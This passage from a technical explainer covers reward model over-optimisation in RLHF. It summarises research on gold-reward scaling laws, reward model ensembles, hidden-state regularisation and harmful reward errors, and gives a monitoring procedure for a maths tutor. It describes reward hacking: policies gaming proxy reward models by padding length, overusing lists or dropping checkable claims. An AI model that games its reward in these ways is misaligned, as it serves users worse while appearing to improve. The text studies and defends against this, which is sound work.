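| Length correction | Can help or harm | No | Only for length |

### Checks for the maths tutor

To check the tutor's reward model, the builder can ask teachers to compare 1,000 new pairs of solutions, use 400 to fit T, and compute ECE and the Brier score on the other 600. All the pairs from one question should go into the same set, either the 400 or the 600.

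An answer key is enough to test for offsets between questions. The builder counts how often a correct solution outscores a wrong solution to the same question, then how often it outscores a wrong solution to a different question. If the rates are 90% and 75%, the reward model may be good enough for best-of-16, but its raw scores are a poor basis for deciding which solutions to withhold.

To check calibration on ties, teachers can pick 100 pairs of correct solutions they consider equally good. Suppose the two scores in a pair differ by 1.5 on average, while correct solutions score an average of only 2.0 above wrong ones. PPO would then push the tutor almost as hard towards a favoured style as towards correct answers. Temperature scaling wouldn't fix this, because it would shrink both gaps by the same factor. The builder should instead add tied pairs to the training data and label each as a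 50% preference, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal.

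## Measuring over-optimisation

Calibration on a fixed set of answers can't show how a reward model will behave once a policy trains against it, because training changes the answers. According to Lambert, the training reward usually keeps climbing, so the run seems to be going well, but other evaluations of the policy peak and then decline. By then the policy is getting reward in ways that don't help users, for example by writing long, confident-sounding answers. The reward model's starting checkpoint affects how far training can go before those evaluations decline.

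### The gold-reward experiment

To find the turning point, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many stages of optimisation, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, treating its scores as the truth and calling them the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using both best-of-N and PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

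They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the usual formula (strictly an upper bound) is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Writing d for √KL, and setting the starting policy's average gold reward to zero, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

A larger α makes true quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. This prediction matters because the team found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence.

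Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise with half the true reward's variance, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high scores then partly selects high noise, so the true reward rises only two-thirds as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

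### A best-of-N example

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL of 4, or about 148 samples. The gain at the peak is α²/(4β) = 1. If a different starting checkpoint lowered β to 0.2 and left α unchanged, the peak would move to a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples.

| N | KL | True gain, β = 0.25 | True gain, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
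| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With β = 0.25, best-of-16 already gives 90% of the largest possible gain, so over-optimisation is a small risk for a builder who uses at most 16 samples. The proxy score would keep rising through every row of the table.

The reinforcement-learning formula is more sensitive to β, because its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20.

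### Effects of size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. With PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, so the only benefit of a larger starting checkpoint was a later and higher peak. But every proxy started from a pretrained GPT-3 model, so the experiment doesn't show how the peak depends on model family or post-training.

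More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data for four epochs did not improve the gold reward, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. The team suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

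Gao and colleagues tested two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's. NVIDIA later had trouble with more capable policies, so this result is a poor basis for assuming that one reward model will suit policies of every size.

More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty coefficient β (a different quantity from the β in these formulas) changed how far the policy moved, but policies at the same KL had about the same gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings.

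PPO also uses much more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so the two methods can't be compared by KL. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak.

### Later tests of the formulas

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to policies trained with methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

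Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed one. Its gold model was a 70B reward model from NVIDIA, and its proxies were trained from Qwen3 base models of 0.6B to 4B on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team found the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples.

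The peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6B proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A rule based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. The √(log M) rule also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the average gain:

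gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the policy's KL budget, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution grows like √(2 log m). Beyond that point, a larger KL budget brings no further guaranteed gain. The paper therefore recommends increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. Its upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons would support about three to ten times as many best-of-N samples.

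For the maths tutor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs would raise √(log M) by only 12%. But the experiment used no human labels. It also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting previously sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs a test with PPO.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

If two reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit both at once. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much these differences come from pretraining. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, using different fine-tuning seeds.

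The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs but often disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected. Two models with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. When one model picked the best of N answers, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate its choice, while models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower.

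The team then combined five reward models at a time. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen by the average score of five models with different pretraining beat the SFT model's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a typical single model. In PPO, gold reward fell most often with single models and least often with the ensembles that had different pretraining.

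The ensembles still shared some mistakes. After PPO for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them.

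All five pretraining runs used the same architecture and web text corpus. Reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in more ways and might share fewer mistakes, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why agreement can mislead

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why adding more reward models soon stops helping. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as this number of independent models would:

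effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of their audits, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent models.

Comparing reward models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models score an answer 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9. The answer may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 2 and all three models have overrated it by about the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of the answer's quality. Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between models miss shared errors for the same reason.

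Afrin and Shihab also tested every combination of five judges on 120 held-out grade-school maths questions, with 32 answers to each. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points over a single judge. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain could be different for a competent tutor.

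### Using the model's hidden states

A builder can also try to preserve more of the starting checkpoint's knowledge. Training with a new, random scalar head can distort the hidden states that pretraining produced. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer beside the scalar head and train both:

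loss = (1 − a) · preference loss + a · text-generation loss

The weight a balances the text-generation loss against the reward loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability. Training on it pushes the hidden states to stay useful for writing text while they adapt to scoring it.

The benefit was largest on unfamiliar test data and with few labels. These results are for reward models built from Gemma 2B Instruct, the first row being for data like the training set:

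| Test | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 68.8 → 71.5 | 72.1 → 73.2 |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 70.3 → 78.7 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 → 73.0 | 71.2 → 73.4 |

Freezing the language model altogether gave much lower scores than this method, so the hidden states do need to change.

Yang and colleagues ran a gold-reward experiment with 20,000 pairs and a Gemma 2B policy. In best-of-N with up to 405 samples, the gold gain reached about 1.5 with the regularised Mistral 7B proxy and 0.5 with the ordinary one. In PPO, gold reward began to fall early with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with the regularised ones. The gold model was also built from Mistral 7B, which could exaggerate the benefit, because regularisation keeps a Mistral proxy closer to its original hidden states and perhaps closer to the gold model too. The Gemma proxy also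 improved, so the shared base model can't be the whole explanation.

There may be a cost, because a regulariser of this kind may also preserve the values inherited from pretraining.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead give the reward model the hidden states from the policy's last layer along with the text. In their method, R2M, a small attention module selects information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own final hidden state, and the head scores the result. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the head. The module can also handle a policy and reward model whose hidden states differ in size.

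The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama 3 8B Instruct policy, which scored 22.9 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, kept fixed | 28.4 |
| Head retrained each round, no policy states | 31.0 |
| Policy states added, no retraining | 24.4 |
| Random noise in place of policy states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

The noise result suggests that the gain comes partly from useful information in the policy's states, not just from the extra parameters. But R2M builds its new training pairs from the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the reward model overrates lists, these pairs would train it to overrate them more confidently. Huang and colleagues report better final policies, and a more accurate reward model on UltraFeedback, but no curve of gold reward against KL, so their results don't show whether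 the turning point moved. In PIRA's small PPO test, by contrast, the gold reward kept rising.

### Harmful and harmless reward errors

A reward model can be wrong about many answers without harming the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors matter in policy-gradient training. As in the reward-variance example, how much training changes an answer's logit depends on the answer's probability as well as its score, so an error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. It also usually doesn't matter whether a bad answer scores far below the average or only slightly below it, because training makes the answer less likely either way.

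Some reward model errors speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time and a bad one (−1) the rest of the time.

| Answer | Push with the true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer also scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad, all together | −0.386 | −0.014 |

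With the true rewards, the mediocre answer gains about 26 times as fast as the excellent one. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long in a simplified policy with exact gradients. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this problem.

Scoring a bad answer above the best one is the clearly harmful error, because it leads to reward hacking. Giving a common bad answer a middling score can also slow training, for the reason shown in the table.

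These categories depend on how the builder uses the reward model. A best-of-1,000 sample will often include answers that the policy writes only once in a thousand tries, so the reward model's errors on rare answers matter. A reward model that can't distinguish mediocre answers from bad ones would choose poorly whenever a batch contains no excellent answer.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to modify the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training wouldn't reinforce that answer. They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 reward models, with another reward model providing the gold reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, so a builder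 still has to run the optimisation to see its effect.

### A procedure for the maths tutor

The builder can start with best-of-N, because every candidate reward model can score the same answers. The tutor writes 1,024 answers to each of 200 held-out questions, and the answer key marks them. The builder doesn't need new samples for each smaller N. After sorting the S answers to a question from lowest to highest reward-model score, the chance that the answer in position i wins a random batch of N is

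C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and N = 2, the chances are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the answer-key results with these weights gives the expected accuracy for each N.

The builder should compare whole curves, because they can cross. Suppose reward models from two starting checkpoints have α = 1.2 with β = 0.4, and α = 1 with β = 0.25. The first is better at N = 4 (0.70 against 0.64), the two are about equal at N = 16, and the second is better at N = 148 (1.00 against 0.80). Either checkpoint could be used for best-of-4, but the first would do worse under heavier optimisation. The best candidates should still be tested with a short PPO run, since a reward model that does well in best-of-N can train a poor policy.

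During PPO, the builder should save checkpoints regularly and have each one answer the same 1,000 held-out questions. The main plot should show the reward model's average score, answer-key accuracy and the win rate against the starting policy, as scored by a separate judge, with √KL on the horizontal axis. A second plot should track answer length, the share of answers with lists and anything else the policy seems to be using more often.

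The answer key is the best check on correctness because it doesn't depend on the reward model's training. The separate judge, which scores the explanations, should come from a different model family than the reward model and the policy, and it shouldn't have trained on the builder's preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated one another's choices, and that a larger judge trained on the same preference data missed some reward hacking that a prompted PaLM 2 model detected. If the tutor and its reward model started from Llama, for example, the builder could prompt a strong Gemma or Qwen instruct model and show it each pair of answers in both orders.

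A judge from another model family can still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two judges from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Teachers should therefore compare about 200 pairs of explanations, including some from late in training, and the builder should use the judge that agrees with them most often.

Suppose a run gives these results:

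| √KL | Reward-model score | Answer-key accuracy | Judge's win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 62% | 50% | 310 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 66% | 58% | 330 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 64% | 360 |
| 4.5 | 2.1 | 69% | 63% | 450 |
| 6.0 | 2.6 | 66% | 57% | 610 |
| 7.5 | 3.0 | 63% | 52% | 780 |

The drop in win rate from 64% to 63% could easily be noise, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the drop to 57% is about three times the standard error of the difference. A sensible rule, which the builder should set before the run, is to stop when either outside measure has been clearly below its best value at two checkpoints in a row. Here that happens at 7.5, and the builder keeps the checkpoint from 3.0, which did as well as the one from 4.5 and gave shorter answers.

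The builder should then test the chosen checkpoint again on new questions. If accuracy peaks too early to be useful, the builder can collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model before continuing. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. They didn't test this prediction, so the builder should plot each new round the same way.
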